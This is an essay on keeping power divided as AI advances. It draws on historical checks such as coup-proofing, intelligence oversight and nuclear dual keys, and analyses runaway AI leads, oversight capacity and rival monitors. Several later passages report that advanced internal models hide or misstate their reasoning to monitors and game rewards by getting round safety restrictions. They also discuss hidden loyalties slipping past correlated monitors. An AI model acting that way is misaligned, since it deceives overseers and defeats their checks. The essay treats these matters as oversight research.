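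A presidential guard can make a ruler safer even if it provokes more coup attempts. About half of the world's coup attempts between 1950 and 2010 succeeded. Suppose a country has a 4% chance of an attempt each year, and so a 2% chance of a successful coup. If a new guard halves the success rate to 25%, the ruler is safer as long as the yearly chance of an attempt stays below 8%. But a guard that angers the army and can't resist it leaves the ruler less safe than having no guard. Ghana's first president, Kwame Nkrumah, gave his guard regiment better equipment than the army had. The officers who overthrew him in February 1966 listed this among their grievances, and the guard surrendered within a day.

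If the counterweight fights, a quick coup can become a war. In April 1965 officers in the Dominican Republic rebelled against the government, and a separately commanded force with its own tanks fought them. The fighting grew into a civil war, and the United States sent troops. De Bruin identifies such escalation as one of the main risks of counterbalancing.

Divided forces may also fight worse against foreign enemies. In *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars*, Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt (2011) compared battlefield losses in wars between 1967 and 1999. The more a state had divided its ground forces relative to its opponent, the worse its losses were compared with the opponent's. This disadvantage would matter greatly to a government in an AI arms race.

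These comparisons are hard to interpret because rulers who fear a coup are the most likely to divide their forces, which can make counterbalancing seem to provoke coups more than it does. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) builds on research suggesting that a dictator can divide his forces successfully only at the right moment, since the army may retaliate. The risk of retaliation is another reason to divide control of AI weapons before any commander has them.

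A more serious limitation is that counterbalancing usually protects the ruler. A presidential guard answers to the president, so it helps against mutinous generals but not against a president who wants to stay in power illegally. De Bruin told Hamilton College that she had never expected anyone to think her book relevant to the United States until Donald Trump refused to accept his election defeat. Her results support dividing AI weapons as a defence against an ambitious general or a disloyal supplier. Restraining a head of state would require at least one force that answers to someone else.

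American state governors command their own National Guard units, but the president can take control of them. In September 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the Guard to keep black students out of a school in Little Rock. To enforce a court's ruling, President Dwight Eisenhower put the same soldiers under federal command and sent army paratroopers to escort the students in. Few people today regret that he could do this, but a president with worse aims would have similar legal tools.

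### The CIA and the Church Committee

Congress tried to divide intelligence powers when it created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The National Security Act of 1947 gave the agency no "police, subpoena, law-enforcement powers, or internal-security functions", because some members feared an American secret police. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) would deal with threats at home.

In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee under Frank Church found that the CIA had spied on Americans at home, which it had no authority to do. Its officers opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973. Under a programme called CHAOS, they put about 300,000 names into a computer index and kept files on some 7,200 Americans. The National Security Agency obtained copies of millions of private telegrams from the telegraph companies. The FBI did have authority at home,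 and used it to disrupt lawful political groups.

The 1947 law did keep the CIA from arresting people, but it did much less to limit secret collection, since almost nobody outside the agency could see what it was collecting. The FBI also gave the National Security Agency names to look for in intercepted messages, and the CIA gave the FBI copies of letters. Dividing the agencies' legal powers achieved little while they shared information freely and answered to the same president.

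Rivalry between agencies did stop one plan. In July 1970 Richard Nixon approved proposals from his aide Tom Charles Huston to allow more burglary, mail opening and bugging inside the United States. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, objected, and Nixon withdrew his approval within two weeks. Hoover had authorised plenty of abuses himself and was probably protecting his bureau from exposure and interference, though Madison's system does not depend on better motives than that. But Hoover could block only what he knew about and disliked, and the CIA went on opening letters for more than two years.

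The wider abuses ended after outsiders exposed them. Activists burgled an FBI office in 1971 and sent its files to newspapers, and in December 1974 the *New York Times* reported on the CIA's domestic spying. Congress then created permanent intelligence committees and in 1978 required a special court's approval for most national security wiretaps inside the country. The 1947 ban went almost unenforced for more than 25 years, so a ban on using AI for domestic surveillance would need inspectors from the start.

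### Balancing against a would-be hegemon

Waltz and many other theorists expect states to unite against any power that threatens to dominate them. They drew this idea largely from modern Europe, where no state has conquered the rest. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) tests this idea on other systems of states, because evidence from modern Europe cannot show that it applies to them.

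Their eight case studies cover the Assyrian empire, Persia and the Greek cities, Rome (in two studies), ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. They defined hegemony as one state's effective control over the foreign policy of others. They examined separately whether states tried to balance and whether a balance resulted. This separation favored the theory, which could be right about how states behave even if an outside cause overwhelmed their efforts.

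Divided power has repeatedly given way to hegemony. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) concluded in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* that more than two thousand years of evidence contradicts any theory that predicts a general tendency towards balance. Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the subject in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* and also found strong grounds for rejecting the idea that balance is the normal condition.

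Kaufman and his co-editors suggest several reasons why balancing fails:

- **Free riding.** Stopping a hegemon benefits every threatened state, including those that contribute nothing, so each has a reason to leave the fighting to others. Only about 30 Greek cities joined the alliance that defeated Persia in 479 BCE, and others fought on the Persian side.
- **Profit.** A rising power can offer its neighbours a share of the gains. The Chinese state of Qin kept its rivals divided with separate deals and bribes to their officials, and by 221 BCE it had conquered all six of them.
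- **The wrong enemy.** States often cannot tell who will become the greatest threat. In about 200 BCE, Pergamon and Rhodes asked Rome for help against Macedon, and within 60 years Rome dominated Greece.
- **Resistance to reform.** A state may need to copy a rival's army or administration to survive, but powerful people at home may lose by the change and block it.

A conqueror also grows faster when it can draw strength from the land and people it conquers. Assyria did this so well that its enemies needed centuries to destroy it.

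Defenders of balance-of-power theory have narrowed it. Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, found that the European great powers consistently united against land powers that came close to dominating the continent, but not against weaker leading land powers. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) studied five centuries of alliances and found that states seldom united against the leading sea power. The more dominant it became, the fewer and smaller the opposing coalitions were, and the more often states allied with it. They explain that sea powers mostly want access to markets, whereas land powers are more likely to want their neighbours' territory.

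Other defenders reply that alliances were never the main way great powers balanced against each other. Since 1816, great powers have usually matched competitors by building up their own forces and promptly copying new weapons, and have almost never formed firm coalitions in peacetime. If these defenders are right, the spread of AI technology matters more for the balance of power than any treaty among states that are behind in AI.

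Levy and Thompson's result suggests that other countries may not unite against a leader in AI. A country whose companies sell AI services worldwide looks more like a sea power than an invading army, and its customers have reasons to join it. Amodei's coalition would depend on this attraction. But such a leader could later gain the ability to dominate its partners without doing anything to alarm them. Europe's coalitions often formed late, but they usually had time to recover because even Napoleon needed years to conquer his neighbours.

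### Britain's veto over the atomic bomb

Britain once had a formal veto over American use of the atomic bomb. In August 1943, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to pool their countries' atomic research. The *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943) barred each country from using the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. The United States would pay most of the production costs, and Churchill let the president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war.

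Britain used its right of consent once, when it agreed to the use of the atomic bomb against Japan. Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson told the committee of his government's agreement on 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first test explosion, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945). Britain could not have physically stopped the Americans, who had the bombs, the aircraft and the crews. In his memoirs, Truman wrote that the final decision on "where and when to use the atomic bomb was up to me".

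The partnership weakened soon after the war. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 to continue full collaboration until both sides chose to end it. The State Department noted that after Roosevelt died, American officials had no authenticated text of the agreement and had to ask the British for a photocopy. In November 1945 Truman signed a new promise of "full and effective cooperation". The British had given up atomic projects at home during the war and now wanted help building their own plants. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, according to Arneson in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then strictly limited what American officials could share.

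From July 1946 Britain and the United States split new uranium ore equally, so Britain piled up far more than it needed while the American programme ran short. Arneson reports that the United States reopened negotiations in late 1947 partly to get that stockpile and a bigger share of the ore from the Belgian Congo. Influential senators, including Arthur Vandenberg, had been disturbed to learn of the consent clause and pressed for its removal.

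The settlement of 7 January 1948 ended the clause, and with it Britain's veto. Britain also gave up much of its ore stockpile, the one thing the Americans needed from it. The United States got most of the available ore from then on, and the countries exchanged information in nine areas, though less freely than Britain wanted. American officials recorded the settlement as a committee minute so that the Senate would not have to approve it. Hansard (1954) records a member of Parliament asking Churchill about an assertion in Vandenberg's published papers that linked the agreement to Marshall Aid.

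Britain tried to recover some influence during the Korean War. In December 1950 Truman told the prime minister, Clement Attlee, that he would not use the atomic bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether to put this in writing. Jessup (1950) recorded in *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* that Truman refused, saying that writing down a man's word did not make it any better. The next day Truman's advisers replaced the promise with a weaker public statement that he wished to keep Attlee informed. American officials later asked the British to delete the original promise from their minutes. The British kept it in their own files but cut it from the copy they exchanged with the Americans.

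The Quebec Agreement failed as a check even though the two governments were close allies and neither openly broke the consent clause. Two leaders made the agreement in secret, and American legislators had never agreed to it. A treaty on shared AI would have firmer support if Congress approved it, but a later Congress could still pass a conflicting law.

### Civilian custody of American warheads

The 1946 Act also divided control of the bomb inside the United States by creating a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. From January 1947 the commission had custody of the weapons, and the armed forces needed the president's order to get them. When the military asked for custody in 1948, Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop an atomic bomb.

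The division worked partly because the nuclear core of an early bomb was a separate part that a crew inserted before use. The commission could therefore keep the cores while the air force stored and practised with the rest. A State Department staff study (1952) describes how Truman approved sending non-nuclear components overseas without authorising anyone to use atomic weapons.

Civilian custody then eroded step by step. In April 1951, fearing a wider war in Asia, Truman transferred nine complete bombs to the air force. Eisenhower transferred many more so that the military could respond quickly to a Soviet attack. In the late 1950s, new weapons came with the core sealed inside, which made separate storage impossible. By 1967 the armed forces had custody of the whole finished stockpile. Each transfer had a reasonable military justification, so no president had to defy the law or dismiss the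 commissioners.

Even at its strongest, this arrangement restrained generals but not presidents. Truman also had a special committee to advise him on atomic weapons, made up of the secretaries of state and defence and the commission's chairman, according to the National Security Council's *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons*. The committee could not block his orders. A civilian agency that held the weights of a military AI model would be in a similar position if the president could order it to hand them over.

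### Dual keys in NATO

The United States and its European allies adopted a stronger form of shared control in the late 1950s. Under a 1958 agreement, Britain took 60 American Thor missiles. British crews operated the missiles, while American officers kept custody of the warheads. Launching a missile required one key from a British officer and another from an American officer, so either government could prevent a launch. Italy and Turkey received Jupiter missiles under similar terms.

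Dual control depended on physical security as well as legal agreements. In 1960 members of Congress who toured NATO bases saw allied aircraft ready for take-off and loaded with American bombs. In some places, one American sentry with a rifle was almost all that kept the allied pilots from taking the bombs. In June 1962 John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. These locks, called permissive action links, prevent soldiers who have a weapon from arming it without a code that someone else holds.

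| Arrangement | Who held the weapons | What the other party could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec Agreement, 1943–48 | The United States | Britain could refuse consent and withhold uranium | Britain consented once and then gave up its veto |
| Civilian custody, 1947–67 | The Atomic Energy Commission | The military had to ask the president | Presidents gradually transferred the weapons |
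| Thor missiles in Britain, 1958–63 | Britain had the missiles, the United States the warheads | Either could stop a launch | Both kept their veto until Britain retired the missiles |

The dual key left the partners unequal. The United States had thousands of other weapons that it could use without British consent, while the British could not fire a Thor alone. A host country's veto covered only the missiles it operated. To help end the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy's government secretly promised the Soviet Union that it would remove the Jupiters from Turkey, and it did not tell the Turks about the deal.

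Allies could also decide that a veto was too expensive. When American cruise missiles came to Britain in 1983, the British government could have bought them and had a dual key, which would have let British officers block a launch. Margaret Thatcher declined because of the cost and relied on an understanding from the early 1950s that any use of American bases in Britain would be a joint decision. Without a key, Britain depended on the president to honour that understanding.

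### What an arrangement for AI could copy

The vetoes that lasted gave each party control over something the other could not easily replace. Split keys, data centres in several countries and chips that need regular permission to run could do the same for a shared AI project, but only if the project included most of a leading country's compute. Otherwise that country could use the rest of its compute without its partners' consent, and their veto would be like Turkey's, which covered only a small part of an arsenal.

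Legislatures can also give keys to people whom the head of state cannot dismiss, who would then have the kind of legal independence that allowed the justices to rule against Truman. Inspection rights are harder to copy because a government can hide a model more easily than a missile base. Without inspections, though, a legal limit may last no longer in practice than the CIA's did.

Divided control can also be lost more subtly, for the sake of convenience. Civilian custody of the bomb ended because quick access became more valuable and because sealed bombs, which replaced those with removable cores, made separate custody awkward. Developers will face similar pressure if approval rules slow down an AI system that has to react within seconds. A law could require the legislature to vote again before anyone replaces a system that allows divided control with one that a single person can control.

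Technical design cannot easily reproduce people's willingness to resist plotters or obey a court. If Truman had refused to give back the steel mills, he would still have needed officials to keep running them.

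## Whether AI removes the conditions for balance

A president with enough capable AI could run seized steel mills without any officials. Power would then stay divided only if rivals had comparable AI, could see a threat in time to respond, and had systems that did not all fail in the same way.

### How a small lead could run away

The argument that comparable means will disappear starts from the pace of research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and estimate that AI systems' total cognitive work grows more than 500 times as fast as people's. Once AI does about as much thinking as humanity, total research effort would grow nearly as fast as AI's cognitive work. Some of that effort would go into improving AI, which would speed up research again. If this makes the growth rate itself keep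 rising (super-exponential growth), a small early lead gets proportionally larger even when every actor follows the same growth path.

Amodei thinks the feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI has already started. He wrote in January 2026 that AI was substantially speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models, and that one generation might build the next by itself within one or two years. He compares the result to a new country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and thinking ten times as fast as anyone else.

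A little arithmetic shows why the type of growth matters so much. Let x be an actor's AI capability. Under plain exponential growth, capability grows in proportion to its size (dx/dt = gx), so actors that start at 1.1 and 1.0 both multiply by the same factor and the 10% lead stays at 10%. Now suppose that better AI also raises the growth rate, so that dx/dt = x². An actor that starts at x₀ then reaches

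x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t).

| Time | Leader | Follower | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 83% |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 1,000% |

Nearly all of the gap between the leader and the follower opens at the end. At time 0.8 the leader is less than twice as capable as the follower, but shortly afterward it is eleven times as capable. Rivals who waited for an alarming gap before acting would have very little time left to respond.

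The follower also never falls further behind in time. It reaches 1.1, the leader's starting point, at time 0.09, and it would reach 110 at time 0.99, again 0.09 after the leader. A steady lag of a few months is therefore compatible with a runaway lead, because each month brings more progress than the last.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a gentler curve, e^(t²), with the leader one unit of time ahead. The leader is about 20 times as large as the follower at time 1 and about 150 times at time 2.

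### What the model leaves out

Diminishing returns could reverse the result. If good ideas get harder to find, so that dx/dt is the square root of x, the same two actors reach 36.6 and 36 after ten units of time, and the lead shrinks to under 2%. The argument therefore depends on whether doubling an actor's AI capability more than doubles its speed of progress. Nobody has shown that it does over a long period.

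The x² curve reaches infinity at time 0.91, which no real process can do, so shortages of chips, electricity or experimental results must slow the leader at some point. It is much harder to say whether they will do so before its lead is decisive. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research to speed up most in fields that depend on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. A country might pull far ahead in software and still need years to build factories and robots, and its ruler would need human soldiers in the meantime.

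Copying helps the follower. Suppose that, besides its own growth of x², the follower closes a fixed fraction k of the gap to the leader, y, in each unit of time. The leader's proportional growth rate is then y, and the follower's is x + k(y − x)/x. The follower's rate is higher while x is below k and lower once x is above it, so copying at a fixed speed shrinks the leader's proportional lead for a while, and then the lead grows again. To keep a balance under these conditions, copying would have to speed up along with research, which is a demanding standard for laws that mandate diffusion. Theft is faster, because a state that steals the model weights immediately reaches the leader's level, provided it has the compute to run them.

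A lead can also grow without any feedback loop if growth rates differ. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 3% a year while the other grows by 1.5%, the first will be 2.8 times as large after 70 years. At 30% and 15%, it reaches that ratio in a little over eight years. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian states could grow faster because they can reinvest more of their output and ignore environmental rules. They also expect whoever is ahead to use a temporary advantage to buy up minerals, sites for power stations and patents before others see their value. Such purchases could preserve the lead even after the leader's growth slows.

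### The gap between developers in public

As of December 2026, public tests show no developer far ahead of the others. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations into one index. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Anthropic's strongest public model first, with 65 points. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has 62, based on the five-point gain reported in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and Google's best model has 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The three companies are within four points of each other, on a scale where the median comparable model scores 40.

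The lead also changes hands. An Anthropic model led on 27 October, and a Google model overtook it the next day (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Google had recently been well behind. In September it released its first model above its lightweight class in more than seven months. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which used an earlier version of the index, reports that this model scored 23 points more than the previous one and put Google back among the top three. This is good evidence that a rich company can still catch up, but weaker evidence that a parliament, or a middle-sized country without Google's chips, could do the same.

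Open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded, are a better guide to what those actors could have. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured their lag by taking the best one's score on 3 December and finding the day a public closed model first reached it. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

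Sources disagree about whether this lag is growing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of task a model can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But when Artificial Analysis moved its index to harder and mostly private tests in October, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model, Kimi, grew from 3 points to 12. Kimi's weights had not yet been released, and Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that the models people could already download were 26 points behind. *How far behind are open models?* also found a longer lag on private tests (8–10 months) than on public ones (4–6 months). The most likely explanation is that developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to public tests. That makes the private tests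 more trustworthy and the true lag probably longer than three months.

Close scores can also hide differences between the leaders. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, was two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall on Epoch AI's index but three points behind it in software engineering. Epoch AI then tested the newer models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard expected of an employee, 17 points below Fable 5.2, though the two roughly tie on the index.

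All these figures are consistent with ordinary competition, but also with the early rows of the table above, where the lead is still small. If AI progress were ten times as fast, a three-month lag would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

### How far AI has automated AI research

The better test of the runaway argument is how much AI speeds up its own development. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

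If AI finished that 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). At 90%, it would go ten times as fast. The remaining human work therefore strongly limits the speed-up until AI's share is quite high, and then the limit weakens quickly. The real effect in August could have been smaller, because AI-led work also takes time, or larger, because AI helps people with the work they lead.

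The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). The update's forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so their forecast and Anthropic's figure may not be fully independent evidence.

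Hong's results point to slower progress. None of the six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any task. They reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and were poor at picking out the important findings. An AI company can get round some of these faults by giving its models work that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster. It is harder to see how such models could choose the direction of a research programme. But Hong tested publicly available models, and the companies have better ones.

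### What the companies have not released

More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely, and some want the companies to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, but some of the models' results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

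Public rankings cannot show the size of such a lead because they record when a company releases a model, not when it first had one. Suppose one company releases every model as soon as it is ready and another waits nine months. If their released models tie, the second company is actually nine months ahead. Raschka gives the same caveat about the lag of open-weight models, since the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

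Mills reports that employees and outside researchers are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the leading companies did that, the error could become much worse. The best public closed model would stop improving, open-weight models would match it within months, and the measured gap would fall to zero even though the real gap could be growing. Competitors would also lose a way to catch up, because they could no longer study a leading model's answers or train their own models on them.

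A company that thinks a model is too dangerous for customers might still use it to do research, write security software and advise executives, which would give the company exclusive access. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company may slow down or hold back. For the balance of power, not training the model is safer than keeping it internal, because then nobody has it.

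Two companies have such models, which is mildly reassuring because each may be able to recognise what the other is doing. But this does not help anyone else, since the two companies could balance each other and still both have a decisive lead over the legislatures and courts that are supposed to supervise them.

### Whether overseers can keep up

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity, reaction time and reach to deal with obstacles. They add that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because events can disrupt the loop.

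Legislatures and courts respond slowly. After Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March 2026, a judge temporarily blocked the government's measures within 17 days, but her final ruling took 171 days and the appeals court's ruling took 200. Google released four models in seven weeks that autumn. If AI progress sped up tenfold, a 200-day case would span as much development as now takes about five and a half years. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare such an acceleration to a century in which technology advanced as usual but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

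Emergency orders show that courts can move faster when they want to, and AI could help them and other overseers do so. It could read every document in a case overnight, check an agency's logs against the law, or explain to a committee what a classified system does. How much this helps depends on the AI tools and information the overseers have.

Legislatures and courts currently seem to have ordinary office software. The US House of Representatives announced in September 2025 that it would give thousands of its staff Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and judges in England and Wales have had a version since 2025. These tools save time on summaries and drafts but give no access to unreleased models, and Microsoft also sells to the executive. The six METR staff inside Anthropic are closer to what oversight needs, but they have no power to compel anyone.

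Overseers may not need as much compute as the people they watch. Suppose an agency's AI systems take a million actions a day and an auditor has enough compute to check a random 1% of them. If one action in a thousand is an abuse, the auditor will find about ten a day and has almost no chance of missing them all. If the only abuse is a single order to retrain the army's drones, the auditor has a 99% chance of missing it. A modest amount of compute is therefore enough to expose a routine practice such as illegal surveillance, but rare and decisive acts need an overseer's approval before anyone can carry them out.

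Random checks also work only if the logs are complete and the auditing model is good enough to recognise an abuse. More compute is a poor substitute for a better model, since a thousand copies of a weak auditor may all overlook the same trick. Mills's sources report that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for their monitors. A legislature whose best AI is a year behind could check every explanation and still believe the misleading ones. Access to current models probably matters more for oversight than a large data centre, and it costs much less to provide.

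### Whether rival systems would catch one another's faults

Several plans for dividing power rely on one company's AI to check another's. The companies' models have different strengths, and six models each led at least one of the nine tests when Artificial Analysis introduced its new index. But models with different strengths can still have the same blind spots.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. Neither paper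 studied secret loyalties, and a rival company would have no reason to build the same loyalty into its models. The findings give more reason to worry about accidental faults and about tricks that work on every monitor.

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of hidden loyalties. If their misses are independent, only 1% get past both, but if the second misses half of what the first misses, 5% do. Replacing that second monitor with a weaker one that misses 20%, but independently of the first, would cut the 5% to 2%. Buyers who choose a second monitor for its high test scores may therefore get less protection than they would from one that makes different mistakes.

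Models from different developers can have similar faults for several reasons. Developers train on much of the same internet text, and both Anthropic and OpenAI use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Mills describes how more capable models get better at "gaming" these rewards, for example by getting round a safety restriction when that raises the score. A competitor's model trained in the same way might not reliably detect or report this behaviour. If every agency's system also ran on one supplier's cloud, an intruder there could affect all of them, however different the models were.

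A company that trains its models on the answers of a leading competitor's models narrows the gap in capability, but its models may also pick up the leader's errors. Copying can therefore make rivals more equal in capability but worse at checking one another. A government that wants rivals to be close in capability and good at checking one another would need some developers to build their own models from separate data, which costs more than copying.

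### What to measure

The most important unknown is how far companies' best internal models are ahead of their public ones, and companies could report this without releasing the internal models. Embedded evaluators could run the same private tests on each company's best internal and public models every three months, and publish both scores after a delay. If the internal models stayed only a few months ahead and several companies remained close together, the case for a runaway lead would weaken. If one company's internal lead grew with each test, governments would have a warning before it became a runaway lead. The evaluators would need a way to confirm that they had tested each company's best model.

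A second measurement would test the growth model directly. Companies could give similar research projects to teams with and without the newest AI, and record how long each takes and how good the results are. Repeating this with each generation of AI would show whether better AI keeps speeding up progress or whether the need for experiments and chips limits it. If the speed-up rose from 1.5 times to 3 and then 10 over successive generations, that would be much stronger evidence of accelerating progress than a rising share of AI-led work.

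The useful measures for overseers are how much older the best model available to a court, committee or auditor is than the executive's, and how long after a violation an order stops it. Auditors could also plant hidden loyalties in test models and count how many get past all the available monitors combined, which would be hard to estimate from each monitor's own miss rate.

Armed forces could publish the share of their tasks that still need a person's consent, from moving supplies to firing on a target. A high share might be misleading, since a coup needs only a few battalions. A legislature should also ask how large a force one person could send into the capital if everybody else refused to help.
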